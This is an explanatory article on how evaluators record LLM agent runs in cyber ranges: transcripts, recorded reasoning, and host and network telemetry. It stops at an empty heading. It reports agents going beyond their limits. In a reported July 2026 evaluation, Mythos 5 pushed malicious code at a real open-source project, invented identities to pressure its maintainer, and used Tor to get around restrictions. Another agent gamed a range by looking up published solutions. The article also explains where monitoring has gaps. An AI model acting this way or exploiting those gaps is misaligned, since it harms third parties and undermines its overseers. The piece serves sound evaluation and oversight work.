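# Recording what language-model agents do in cyber ranges: commands, tool calls, reasoning and network effects

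## What happens when a language-model agent works in a cyber range?

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines for practising or testing attack and defence without risk to live systems. The *cyber range* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a sandbox for hands-on training and exercises, and seems to be written for human trainees. Evaluators have since started using ranges to test artificial intelligence as well. They give a large language model control of one machine, set it a goal elsewhere in the network, and see how far it gets. They usually publish a score, but the attempt also leaves behind the commands the model issued, the reasoning it wrote down before issuing them, the logs of the machines it reached, and the traffic between those machines.

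### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, defines an agent by the loop it runs. The agent observes the current state, picks an action, carries it out and reasons over the result before picking the next action, perhaps for many rounds, whereas a bare model answers one prompt with one response.

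"Carries it out" needs unpacking, because a model cannot run a command. A second program does that for it: the scaffold, which some papers call a harness. The scaffold sends the model text, executes what the model requests and determines what the model sees next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes an open-source evaluation framework named Inspect, and one page of its manual, AISI's *Custom Agents*, sets out a minimal loop in a couple of dozen lines of code. One turn goes like this:

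1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt. It contains the instructions, the task, a description of each available tool, and the history of the attempt so far.
2. The model writes a reply. Typically this includes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs (the shell, say, and the command to type into it).
3. The scaffold executes the request on the machine that the evaluators have assigned to the agent.
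4. The scaffold takes whatever came back, including any error message, and adds it to the history.
5. The scaffold sends the lengthened history to the model, and the next turn begins.

The reasoning in step 2 may come from instructions in the prompt or from a separate stretch of reasoning that many recent models produce before their reply. Inspect's standard agent follows a widely used pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Its default instructions, which appear in AISI's *ReAct Agent*, tell the model to "do some reasoning before your actions" and to explain how the tool calls fit its plan, so some of the explanation in the record is there because of the prompt. For the separate reasoning, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed the models in its main experiments 16,000 tokens per call, a token being a word or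 a piece of one. The model's developer may give evaluators this text raw, summarise it or withhold it.

On each call, the model has only the record of the attempt that the scaffold sends it. A long run can exceed the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, so scaffolds drop old messages or use compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues set compaction to start at 130,000 tokens. After compaction, the model works from the summary, but AISI says Inspect still keeps the complete history.

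In the ReAct design, the model ends the loop by calling a special tool to submit its answer. The loop also ends if it reaches a limit that evaluators have set on tokens, messages or time. If the model stops calling tools, or says it is about to submit and then doesn't, the scaffold sends a stock message telling it to proceed or submit. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a human operator did this instead, typing "continue" and giving no tactical advice when the agent paused for instructions during a long session. A message sent to the model partway through a run may therefore come from a person or a program, and it may contain no new information about the task.

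A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first prompt to the end. Some set-ups don't fit this definition neatly because they use several agents. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried one configuration in which a lead agent could create any number of helpers, each with its own loop, and another in which the helpers also shared a communication channel. To work out what happened in such a run, an evaluator has to read several histories that overlap in time.

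### From a single puzzle to a network

Before ranges, the usual test was the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a secret string, the flag. AISI has a suite of 71, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as isolated tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A solver who gets stuck on one puzzle can start the next afresh.

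A cyber range imitates an organisation's servers, workstations and user accounts. Its designers restrict which machines can reach which others, so the agent has to work its way inwards. Something it finds on the first machine may be useless until it reaches the fourth, and the effects of an early mistake stay in the environment. Most of what the agent finds does not help it reach the goal, as in a real company. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a project at Fudan University in Shanghai, has eight such networks with a total of 156 internal machines, of which 43 lie on a path to the goal and 113 are decoys. In the hardest setting, the agent receives only one network address and has up to 500 steps and two hours to take control of as much of the network as it can.

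The argument for testing agents in a cyber range is that an agent that does well on separate tasks may still fail at a long one. *CyScenarioBench*, a private test by the security contractor Irregular, distinguishes single tasks, paths of several steps, and whole campaigns with more than one possible route. According to Irregular, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from errors they caused. Irregular gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible because a short task leaves little room for errors to accumulate.

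Conventional ranges are greatly simplified in one respect: nobody defends them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call them static because the environment changes only in response to what the participant does. Their alternative adds defending agents that monitor the network and respond during the attack, and some of the Fudan ranges also include a simulated defender. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, argues that evaluations should include active defenders, partly because undefended ranges may soon be too easy. A defender makes the logs harder to interpret, however, because the analyst has to separate its actions from the agent's. In an undefended range, nearly every unusual event traces back to the agent or to a fault.

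### How evaluators score a run

The simplest method comes from the puzzles. The evaluators hide a flag, and the scoring program checks whether the agent's answer contains it. If a range holds many flags, the score is the fraction captured. Flags are easy to check and very hard to guess, but a captured flag proves only that the agent obtained the string. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues encountered this problem on Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags. One run collected 19 flags, and a scoring program that compares strings would have accepted them all. The team verified only 14 as legitimate and invalidated the run because the agent had looked up published solutions.

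Milestones give a finer measure of progress. A milestone is a defined intermediate step whose completion the evaluators can check, so they can distinguish a run that stalls at the first machine from one that fails just short of the goal. AISI's range "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, uses milestones. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, by AISI's count. McFadyen and colleagues give the range's length as 32 milestones in one passage and as 32 steps in nine milestones in another, so "five milestones reached" could mean quite different amounts of progress. Milestones also reflect the route that the designers had in mind, and an agent that finds another route could reach the end without completing all of them.

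A third approach ignores the agent's answer and inspects the machines. Liu and colleagues use a program that checks each host for markers, either in a location open to ordinary users, which shows limited access, or, for more demanding tasks, in one reserved for the administrator, which shows full control. On ranges without flags, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues similarly count the machines on which the agent gained the highest privileges. These checks are harder to satisfy with a false report of success, but they can still undercount. In its separate set of website tasks, the Fudan project compares each finding with a reference list to avoid crediting an agent for the wrong weakness, and Liu and colleagues report that agents also found genuine weaknesses outside the benchmark.

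Evaluators score a model together with its scaffold. Liu and colleagues ran several models in scaffolds built by the models' developers. They ran two others in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because those two had no scaffold of their own. A difference in score between two entries in their table could therefore come from the model or the scaffold.

### Who runs the tests, and why they want more than a score

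AI developers test their own models. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, give two examples: Anthropic's use of red teams, people who play the attacker, to probe its Claude models for misuse, and a Google project on how far models can assist with offensive security work. AISI, a prominent government institute, has tracked these abilities since 2023 and made its tests harder each time the models improved, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. University groups, such as the one at Fudan, are usually the ones that publish their ranges for others to use. Contractors supply many of the other ranges. SpecterOps, the security company that published *Cyber Ranges for AI*, designed and built ranges for AISI's research, and Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that they do not end up in the training data for new models.

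All of them have a practical reason to look behind the score, especially when it is zero, because a run can score zero for reasons that don't show a lack of skill. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran one model ten times on Dante, and eight of the runs ended early because the network connection dropped or a tool hung. Liu and colleagues left 12 runs out of their success rates because a model refused to continue on safety grounds. McFadyen and colleagues add that a model may just have run out of its token budget. Each of these causes calls for a different response from someone judging how dangerous a model is. The Fudan toolchain stores how each run ended, along with the model's exchanges and actions, so that the team can tell whether the agent or the equipment failed.

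Nie and colleagues point out that success at the final task does not show whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope, used its evidence faithfully, or spent a reasonable amount of time and money. They conclude that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. Irregular wants to find out where in a long chain of steps a model loses track of what it is doing, but acknowledges that its current tools for measuring how errors build up are coarse.

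### Four kinds of record

An evaluator can use four kinds of record to answer such questions. The transcript, which the scaffold writes, contains the model's requests and the results it received. The recorded reasoning, or chain of thought, contains the model's stated reasons for those requests. Host telemetry, which the machines produce, records the processes, files, log-ins and connections on each machine. Network telemetry records the traffic between machines, in detail ranging from a full copy to a one-line summary per connection.

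Suppose an agent runs a command to list the files in a shared folder on another machine. The transcript contains the command and the list it returned. The reasoning may include a sentence about hoping to find documentation there. Host telemetry records a new process and its start time on the agent's machine, and may record a log-in under a user's name on the other machine. Network telemetry records the connection between the two machines and the amount of data transferred. If the command failed without an error message, or started a process that kept running after the scaffold moved to the next turn, the transcript could look normal while the machines' logs showed something unusual. Analysts get a full trace of a run by joining all four records on one timeline.

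Evaluators often have to work with fewer records, sometimes because the platform limits what they can collect. Dante belongs to the commercial platform Hack The Box. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues complain that Hack The Box does not let customers look inside the target machines or collect their system logs. An evaluator using such a platform has only the records from the agent's side of the connection.

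## What does the agent's own transcript record?

On a platform like Hack The Box, the transcript may be the only record an evaluator has. Its layout depends on the scaffold and can change quickly. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes an open-source agent framework whose logs went through four layouts in fourteen months.

Two documented formats, Inspect's log and OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, are useful guides to what a transcript can hold. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the records software produces about its own operation.

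### The structure of an Inspect log

The latest Inspect release in UK AISI's *Changelog* is version 0.3.287, of 31 October 2026. An Inspect log has three levels. The top level records the evaluation's task, model, settings and overall results. Below that are the runs, which Inspect calls "samples". If evaluators repeat a task ten times, the log holds ten samples for it, each with a different "epoch" number. Each sample contains the conversation with the model and a list of events, such as model calls, tool calls and commands executed on a machine.

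The main items below come from the field lists in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*.

| Item | Where it sits | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Top level, and again in each model call | Any setting the evaluators left at the provider's default |
| Software versions | Top level | The exact revision of the evaluation code |
| System prompt and messages | The sample's conversation, and the input to each model call | Everything, if evaluators turn off sample logging |
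| Tool name and arguments | Tool event | – |
| Returned output | Tool event and sandbox event | Whatever exceeds the length limits |
| Exit status | Sandbox event | The field is optional |
| Token counts | Totals for each sample and for the evaluation | Reasoning tokens, if the provider does not report them |
| Timestamps | Start and end of each event | The end time |
| Score | Sample, with totals at the top level | The score, if the run ended before scoring |

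Some of these fields are easy to misread. The top-level status can be "success" when the agent achieved nothing, because it records whether the evaluation ran to its end. UK AISI's *Log Files* advises analysts to check the status before they use any results, but the agent's performance is in the score. The error field in tool events is for hard errors in the tool, so a shell command that runs and returns "permission denied" may well count as a successful tool call. The exit status is better evidence. It is a number that a program returns when it finishes, and zero conventionally means no error. Inspect stores it as an integer "result" in the sandbox event, which describes the command as the machine executed it.

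The top of the log lists the model the evaluators requested, but another model may have answered some of the calls. Each sample has an optional list of these fallbacks, and the release notes mention "refusal fallbacks", where a second model answers a request that the first one refused. Cyber tasks are likely to provoke refusals, so an analyst should check this list before attributing a whole run to one model. Inspect may also reuse an earlier reply from a cache, and it marks the event when it does.

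Evaluators can change both settings and scores after a run starts. If they raise a token limit midway, the log records the change, its time and its author. If they correct a score afterwards, Inspect keeps the original value in an edit history, with the name of the person who changed it. They can also mark a run as invalid and give a reason, which would have been appropriate for the invalidated run on Dante.

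The log records which limit, if any, stopped each run, and gives two measures of the run's length. Total time is clock time. Working time excludes most of the waiting, such as waiting for a busy model provider or for a person to approve an action. Working time is fairer for comparing two agents' speed, but UK AISI warns that it can undercount.

By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. For the rest, the log contains Inspect's own structured version of the exchange. That is enough for nearly all purposes, but not to establish exactly what the provider received. Evaluators can choose to keep every raw call, which takes more storage.

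Storage is a constraint because the scaffold resends the whole history on every turn. Suppose each turn adds *m* tokens and nothing shortens the history. Call number *k* then sends about *km* tokens, and *N* calls send about *mN*(*N* + 1)/2 in total. With 500 turns of 1,000 tokens, the conversation is 500,000 tokens long, but the inputs add up to roughly 125 million. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages once and referred back to them. UK AISI reports that this and better compression made the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, though logs can still reach several gigabytes. As a result, anyone who reads the events directly sees references in place of large blocks of text until they use Inspect to restore them.

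### One turn in the log

In this invented turn, an agent lists a directory. I have simplified the layout and left out most of the empty fields.

```json
{
  "event": "model",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-20T14:03:07Z",
  "model": "example/model-a",
  "input": "(7 earlier messages)",
  "tools": ["bash", "submit"],
  "output": {
    "reasoning": "I don't know what this folder holds. I'll list it before opening anything.",
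    "tool_call": {
      "id": "call_08",
      "function": "bash",
      "arguments": {"command": "ls /srv/docs"}
    },
    "usage": {"input_tokens": 5210, "output_tokens": 64}
  },
  "completed": "2026-10-20T14:03:11Z"
}
{
  "event": "tool",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-20T14:03:11Z",
  "id": "call_08",
  "function": "bash",
  "arguments": {"command": "ls /srv/docs"},
  "result": "README.txt\nminutes.txt",
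  "truncated": null,
  "error": null,
  "completed": "2026-10-20T14:03:12Z"
}
{
  "event": "sandbox",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-20T14:03:11Z",
  "action": "exec",
  "cmd": "ls /srv/docs",
  "result": 0,
  "output": "README.txt\nminutes.txt",
  "completed": "2026-10-20T14:03:12Z"
}
```

The first event records the call to the model, the second records how the scaffold handled the tool call, and the third records the command on the machine. The identifier `call_08` links the model's request to its result. The model took four seconds to reply, and the command took about one. The exit status of 0 appears only in the third event. Even with all three events, the record doesn't establish that the folder holds only two files, because `ls` omits hidden files by default.

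Some evaluators require approval before a tool call runs. The log then has an extra event recording the approver's decision. The approver can approve, reject or modify the call, pass the decision on, or end the run. If the approver modifies the call, the command that runs differs from the one the model wrote. An analyst who counts commands only from the model's messages would include some that never ran.

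### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each span represents one call to a model, and its recommended name combines the type of operation with the model requested. A separate attribute records the model that answered, so readers can also see here whether a different model was substituted.

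The largest difference from Inspect is that OpenTelemetry leaves out the conversation by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* gives token counts and the name of the answering model the requirement level "Recommended", but the messages sent to the model are "Opt-In", so a program records them only if its user turns them on. In an example in OpenTelemetry's *gen ai*, the message list contains the user's question, the model's tool call with its arguments, and the tool's response. Without these messages, an analyst might learn that an agent called the model 300 times and used two million tokens, but could not reconstruct the conversation. Inspect records the conversation unless evaluators turn it off.

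OpenTelemetry's default of leaving out messages makes sense for commercial software, where prompts can contain private data. Mayoral-Vilches found that security professionals routinely paste live passwords and the names of real servers into their prompts. Evaluators have much less reason to leave messages out in a cyber range, where the company and its staff are fictitious. The conventions can represent most of what evaluators would want to record. OpenTelemetry, for example, has separate attributes for system instructions, tool arguments and an evaluation score.

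The conventions are also less settled than Inspect's format. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development" and has moved the attributes to a separate repository. TrueFoundry's *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions*, a blog post by an AI infrastructure vendor, says "a common vocabulary is emerging, not a finished schema". According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, programs that already use version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep producing that version by default and switch to the newest only if the user asks. Two tools can therefore both follow the conventions and still use different names for the same field, so anyone comparing their records needs to know which version each tool used.

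### What recorded reasoning adds

Commands show what an agent did, and its recorded reasoning may show why. An attempt to log in to a second machine could be one step in a plan to reach a third, or a guess made after other ideas had failed. A stated goal helps evaluators tell which it was. The reasoning may also contain a belief about the network, such as that the file server is on a different subnet. Evaluators can check this belief because they know the range's actual layout. A mistaken belief may explain a series of later commands that otherwise look random.

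Without a record of an agent's reasoning, it is hard to tell why the agent abandoned a path or kept returning to it. For *Cyber-Agent-Flow*, Acosta, Nazim and colleagues recorded prompts, model responses, tool calls, outputs, timings and analysts' notes as an agent worked through a small simulated network. The agent sometimes repeated an identical scan although the earlier result was still valid. The commands alone don't show why. The first result may have dropped out of the model's context, or the model may have treated it as unreliable, or as out of date because the network had changed. Each cause would need a different fix. Acosta and colleagues caution that their observations come from a single run and are not statistically representative.

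Their project also shows how much interpretation a detailed trace can still require. They wanted to know how long the agent spent on each phase of the attack, such as exploring the network or choosing a method. The trace had timings, but the team prompted a language model to estimate these durations from the logs. The model estimated that the agent took about 50 minutes to reach the later stage of the attack. I would treat the breakdown by phase as an analyst's judgement rather than a measurement.

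Reasoning can also show whether the model considered the rules. In the Dante run, the tool calls alone show that the agent looked up solutions. If the model had first written that the task forbade outside help, the evaluators would have evidence that it broke a rule it had noticed. If it had written nothing about rules, an unclear prompt could still plausibly explain the lookups. All of these uses of reasoning rely on the disputed assumption that the written reasons match whatever produced the action.

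### What developers return to testers

According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, developers return a model's reasoning only in some cases, and what they return may be "full or summarized". Inspect puts the reasoning it receives into a block separate from the ordinary reply. Two reasoning blocks that look similar in a log may therefore differ, with one containing the full reasoning and the other a summary.

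For OpenAI's models, evaluators can request a concise summary of the reasoning, a detailed one, or none, though some accounts must verify their organisation first. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, an entry for OpenAI's Ruby library, describes the summary field as "a summary of the reasoning performed by the model". A summary is probably good enough to follow the agent's main plan. It is weaker evidence of whether the agent considered the rules, because it might drop a passing doubt about whether an action is allowed.

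Anthropic's models return "thinking" blocks. *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, a page in the documentation for the third-party library LiteLLM, which connects to many developers' models, shows an example block with readable text and a long string called a signature. Anthropic's servers seem to use the signature to check a block that the scaffold sends back, since Inspect's release notes mention requests that failed with an "invalid signature" error. The signature does not guarantee to the evaluator that the readable text is complete.

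Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the simplest case. Evaluators who run one on their own machines receive its output directly and may only need to configure the software to separate the reasoning from the answer. Acosta and colleagues ran their model locally for a different reason, to keep sensitive network information away from outside companies.

Evaluators cannot read some reasoning at all. Inspect's release notes refer to "redacted" reasoning tokens, which a model has used but whose text is hidden. An encrypted block of reasoning would be just as unreadable. The scaffold could send it back for the model to continue from, but a reader of the log would learn only that it existed.

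An empty reasoning field is therefore ambiguous. According to UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 always reason, so an empty field from either model suggests that the text was unavailable or that nobody requested it. GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on a prompt they treat as easy, even at a high effort setting. The count of reasoning tokens can distinguish these cases if the provider reports it. A field that contains text can also be misleading. At its lowest setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 does no thinking before it starts, and the "reasoning" in the log consists of short progress notes between tool calls.

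These terms apply to ordinary customers. A developer can agree to give a government institute or contractor more, so a published evaluation should state which kind of text its analysts read.

### What is missing when nothing goes wrong

Some gaps in the transcript come from the scaffold's normal operation. Inspect truncates a tool's result if it exceeds a set maximum. The tool event records the size before and after truncation but not the removed text, and the sandbox event keeps at most 100 lines of output. A useful line 5,000 lines into a long listing may therefore reach neither the model nor the analyst. The truncated result is still valuable because it is usually what the model received before choosing its next action.

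When compaction replaces earlier turns with a summary, the analyst can see more than the model could. For example, the log may still contain a result from turn 20 that the summary at turn 60 left out. An analyst can tell what the model had available at turn 61 by reading the input to that call rather than scrolling back through the conversation. The same check applies to earlier reasoning, because evaluators can set Inspect to send all of it back to the model, only the latest part, or none.

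A tool call can also end before its effects do. Each use of Inspect's basic shell tool starts a fresh shell, but UK AISI's *Standard Tools* explains that a detached process continues to run between calls. Evaluators can add instructions that encourage the model to run long jobs this way and check on them later. The log then records the launch and each check, but not what the process did in between, unless the process wrote it to a file that the agent later read.

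Scripts also hide detail. If an agent writes a script that opens 50 files and runs it with one command, the transcript will show one tool call, one output and one exit status. If the model included the script in its tool call, an analyst can read the code and work out what it was supposed to do, but the code doesn't show which branch the script took or which files failed to open. A script the agent downloaded may not appear in the transcript at all.

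The lead agent's own conversation may contain only a helper's final report, but the rest of the helper's work is recoverable if the scaffold records it. Inspect groups events into nested spans, each of which can name its parent, so a reader can trace which agent made which call. Evaluators can also run a finished product, such as Claude Code, inside Inspect through what AISI calls a bridge. Until version 0.3.283, of 21 October 2026, tools that Inspect ran for such an agent did not appear in the transcript as tool events.

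A few actions happen on machines that evaluators cannot access. For example, some developers let a model run Python code on the developer's own servers. Evaluators who allow this tool depend on what the developer's interface returns.

Faults in the logging software can add to these gaps. Before version 0.3.284 of Inspect, an agent that edited a message could also change the copy already logged as model input, so the log might show text that the model had not received at the time. Version 0.3.286 fixed a fault that let some agent commands go unrecorded in the transcript. Both releases date from the last week of October 2026, and most existing logs are older. The list of package versions at the top of a log should show which release produced it, and an analyst should check that before treating a missing event as evidence that nothing happened.

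## What do host and network records add?

Host and network telemetry don't depend on the scaffold's logging. If a scaffold fails to log a command, as some versions of Inspect did, the machine that ran the command may still have a record. Telemetry also covers the time between tool calls, but it reveals very little about the agent's purpose. A host record can show that a program opened a file, but not whether the agent was looking for documentation or a password.

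### Records from the machines

The most useful host record for following an agent is usually the process-creation record. When a program starts, the operating system can log the time, the program's location, its arguments, the user account, and identifiers for the new process and the parent process that started it. An analyst can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree of processes. If an agent launches a script with one tool call and the script starts 30 other programs, the tree links all 30 to the script, including any that ran after the scaffold had moved on. When a script exits before its children do, Linux assigns the children to a new parent, so a list of processes taken later can be misleading, but the creation record still has the original parent.

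A process-creation record shows that a program started, but not what it did afterwards. A Python script that opens 50 files without starting another program is one process, and shell commands such as `cd` create no process. To see the 50 files, evaluators need file records, which identify the process that created, opened, changed or deleted a file. File records rarely include the file's contents, so they can show that a configuration file changed at 14:03, but usually not what it contained before.

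Log-in records give the account, the time, the result and usually the address the log-in came from. On a target machine, they are often the clearest sign that the agent has arrived. They identify the account but not who is using it, so an agent with an employee's password looks like that employee. This is a much smaller problem in most ranges than in a real company, because most ranges have no employees. If a range includes simulated staff who log in and open documents, the analyst also needs their schedule to tell their log-ins from the agent's.

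Four tools, or families of tools, collect most of these records.

| Tool | What it captures | Main costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| auditd (Linux) | System calls and file accesses that match chosen rules; log-ins | Broad rules slow a busy machine; records can be lost when a queue fills |
| Sysmon (mainly Windows) | Process creation with arguments and parent; new files; optionally connections and name lookups | Large volumes without careful filters; log-ins are in a separate Windows log |
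| osquery (several systems) | Current state: running processes, users, open ports, installed software | Scheduled queries miss whatever starts and ends between them |
| eBPF tracing (mainly Linux) | Nearly any kernel event, and some function calls inside programs | Needs administrator rights and expertise; cost grows with the number of events |

auditd is the program that writes out records from the Linux kernel's audit system. Its rules refer to system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. A rule that logs each new program is cheap, because a shell session starts only a few a minute. A rule that logs each opened file can produce thousands of records a second while a machine compiles software. auditd also keeps the account with which a session began, and this normally stays the same when a user switches to the administrator's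 account. If an agent gains higher privileges that way, an analyst can still tell which log-in it started from.

Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, gives each process an identifier that is meant to be unique, which helps on long runs because Windows reuses its ordinary process numbers. Sysmon also stores a hash of the program file, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so an analyst can recognise a renamed program.

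osquery works differently. It presents the machine as a set of database tables, and evaluators query them on a schedule. Suppose a query lists the running processes every five minutes. A command that lasts one second has about a 1 in 300 chance of appearing. osquery can also subscribe to events, which closes most of this gap, but then it takes on the costs of the event source underneath. The scheduled queries are best for comparing a machine before and after a run, for instance to find a user account that wasn't there at the start.

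eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel, which checks them for safety and runs them whenever a chosen event happens. Such a program can discard uninteresting events before they leave the kernel, which keeps the cost down. It can also attach to functions inside ordinary programs, including the functions that encrypt and decrypt their traffic.

### AgentSight

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use that last ability in *AgentSight*, a tool for observing agents at the boundary between the agent's software and the system. AgentSight reads the agent's exchanges with the model from the encryption functions, before the text is encrypted or after it is decrypted. It also collects events from the kernel, such as new processes and file accesses. It then links the two streams, following child processes, and passes the result to a second language model to interpret. Evaluators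 don't have to change the agent's code, so they can use AgentSight with agents built on different frameworks.

In tests, Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight to detect a prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the agent reads), an agent stuck in a wasteful loop, and agents that were delaying one another. They reported an overhead below 3%, but they measured it on software-development work, in which an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a machine under heavy attack traffic.

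A range also complicates the use of AgentSight, which is simplest when the model calls and the commands come from the same machine, as they do with a coding assistant on a laptop. In an Inspect evaluation, the scaffold normally calls the model from one place and executes the commands in another. If the commands run in a container on the same computer, both places share a kernel and one tracer can observe both. If the commands run in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, the evaluators would need a tracer in each place. AgentSight also can't recover reasoning that the model's developer withholds, because that text never reaches the machine in readable form.

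### Records of the traffic

The most detailed network record is a packet capture, a copy of every packet that passes a sensor (a device or program that watches the traffic). If the traffic is unencrypted, an analyst can rebuild the web pages, commands and files it carried. Captures take up a lot of storage. Recording a link that averages 100 megabits per second takes about 45 gigabytes an hour, or 1.5 terabytes over a 34-hour run. Most ranges carry less traffic, but evaluators may have dozens of runs going at once.

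Protocol logs are much smaller than packet captures. Zeek, an open-source network monitor, interprets packets as they pass and writes separate text logs for connections, name lookups, web requests and other activity. A line in the web log might give the time, the two machines, the address requested and the server's response code. That is enough to answer most questions about a run, but once the packets are gone, an analyst can't recover details that Zeek did not extract.

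Intrusion detection systems such as Suricata compare traffic with rules and raise an alert when something matches. An alert about one machine scanning another deserves attention on a company network, but an agent in a range is supposed to scan, so the usual rules produce many alerts about permitted behaviour. Rules for traffic at the edge of the range are more useful because the distinction between permitted and forbidden is clearer there.

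Flow summaries are the most compact network records, listing only the two addresses, the port numbers, the protocol, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes. One might show that the agent's machine sent 48 megabytes to an outside address over six minutes, but not what the data contained. Flow records are so small that evaluators can keep them for every connection in every run, whereas alerts cover only activity that matches a rule somebody wrote.

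Encryption makes these records more alike. Most internet traffic now uses TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, which hides the page requested, the text sent and the files transferred. A packet capture of a TLS connection is large and mostly unreadable, but it still shows the addresses, the timing and the approximate volume of data in each direction. It often shows the name of the site too, because a machine normally looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and then sends it again when it opens the TLS connection. Newer options encrypt both the lookup and the repeated name, so evaluators can't count on having the name unless they control the lookup service.

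Evaluators can recover the contents of encrypted traffic by routing it through a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts it. The agent's machine then has to trust a certificate authority the evaluators created, which a capable agent may notice, and this could affect its behaviour. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, convinced itself during a different evaluation that it was in a simulation, partly because the certificate authorities looked unfamiliar, when it was publishing malware to a live public site. It is unclear whether a proxy was responsible for those certificates, but evaluators who install one should expect the agent to draw conclusions from it.

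### Where the sensors sit

A network sensor records only the traffic that passes it. The obvious place for one is the gateway, where the range connects to the internet or the evaluator's other systems. A sensor there is well placed to detect an agent leaving the range but nearly useless for tracking its progress inside.

A sensor on a router misses traffic between machines on the same subnet. Suppose a router joins a range's office subnet to its server subnet. The sensor records the agent's first connection from an office workstation to a server, but if the agent then moves to another server on the same subnet, that traffic goes through a switch and never reaches the router. In a virtual range, both servers may be on one physical computer, in which case their traffic doesn't cross a cable either. Evaluators can have the switch copy its traffic to a sensor, though a busy switch may drop some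 of the copies, or they can collect connection records on each host.

A sensor's position also affects which machine the traffic appears to come from. Gateways commonly replace the internal addresses of many machines with one shared external address. If 20 agents in separate runs used the same gateway, a sensor outside it would record their traffic as if it came from one machine, and the evaluators would need the gateway's translation log to separate them.

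A well-placed sensor helps only if the software behind it recognises what it collects. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a test in which defending agents used logged events to respond to an automated attacker. Because of a technical mishap, the step for connections to other subnets matched no events throughout the evaluation, which gave it a false-negative rate of 100%. In another mishap, defensive actions turned a machine off, which made it hard to confirm that they had worked.

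### The AISI incident of July 2026

The best public example of using these records together, and of their limits, is an AISI evaluation that went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared a new range with an existing one and tested seven models in 122 runs, of which 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Hacker News rightly warns against treating these counts as rates, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and the models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

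In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise. It spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code accepted into the project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of anything, because AISI had given them open access so that they could download tools. AISI had also disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought this combination made attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The legal news service Out-Law, citing AISI's technical report, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task seem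 impossible to the agent within its intended scope, but agents in other runs misbehaved with correct instructions.

#### The alarm

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring raised an alert after a network record showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic by passing it through relays. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* explains that this looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access and had no apparent need for Tor. The agent was using it to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site where developers share and review code. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines.

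That hour is the response time. Detection took much longer, since the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring caught it, and AISI acknowledges that the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran.

The earlier traffic may have passed without comment because much of it went to GitHub, and an encrypted connection to GitHub looks much the same whether an agent is downloading a tool, as AISI intended, or proposing malicious code to a stranger. A sensor can recognise Tor traffic, however, without reading its content, by comparing flow records with a list of Tor relay addresses, most of which are public. If the agent had never used Tor, AISI's network records might have contained nothing strange enough to prompt anyone to read the transcript.

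#### The explanation

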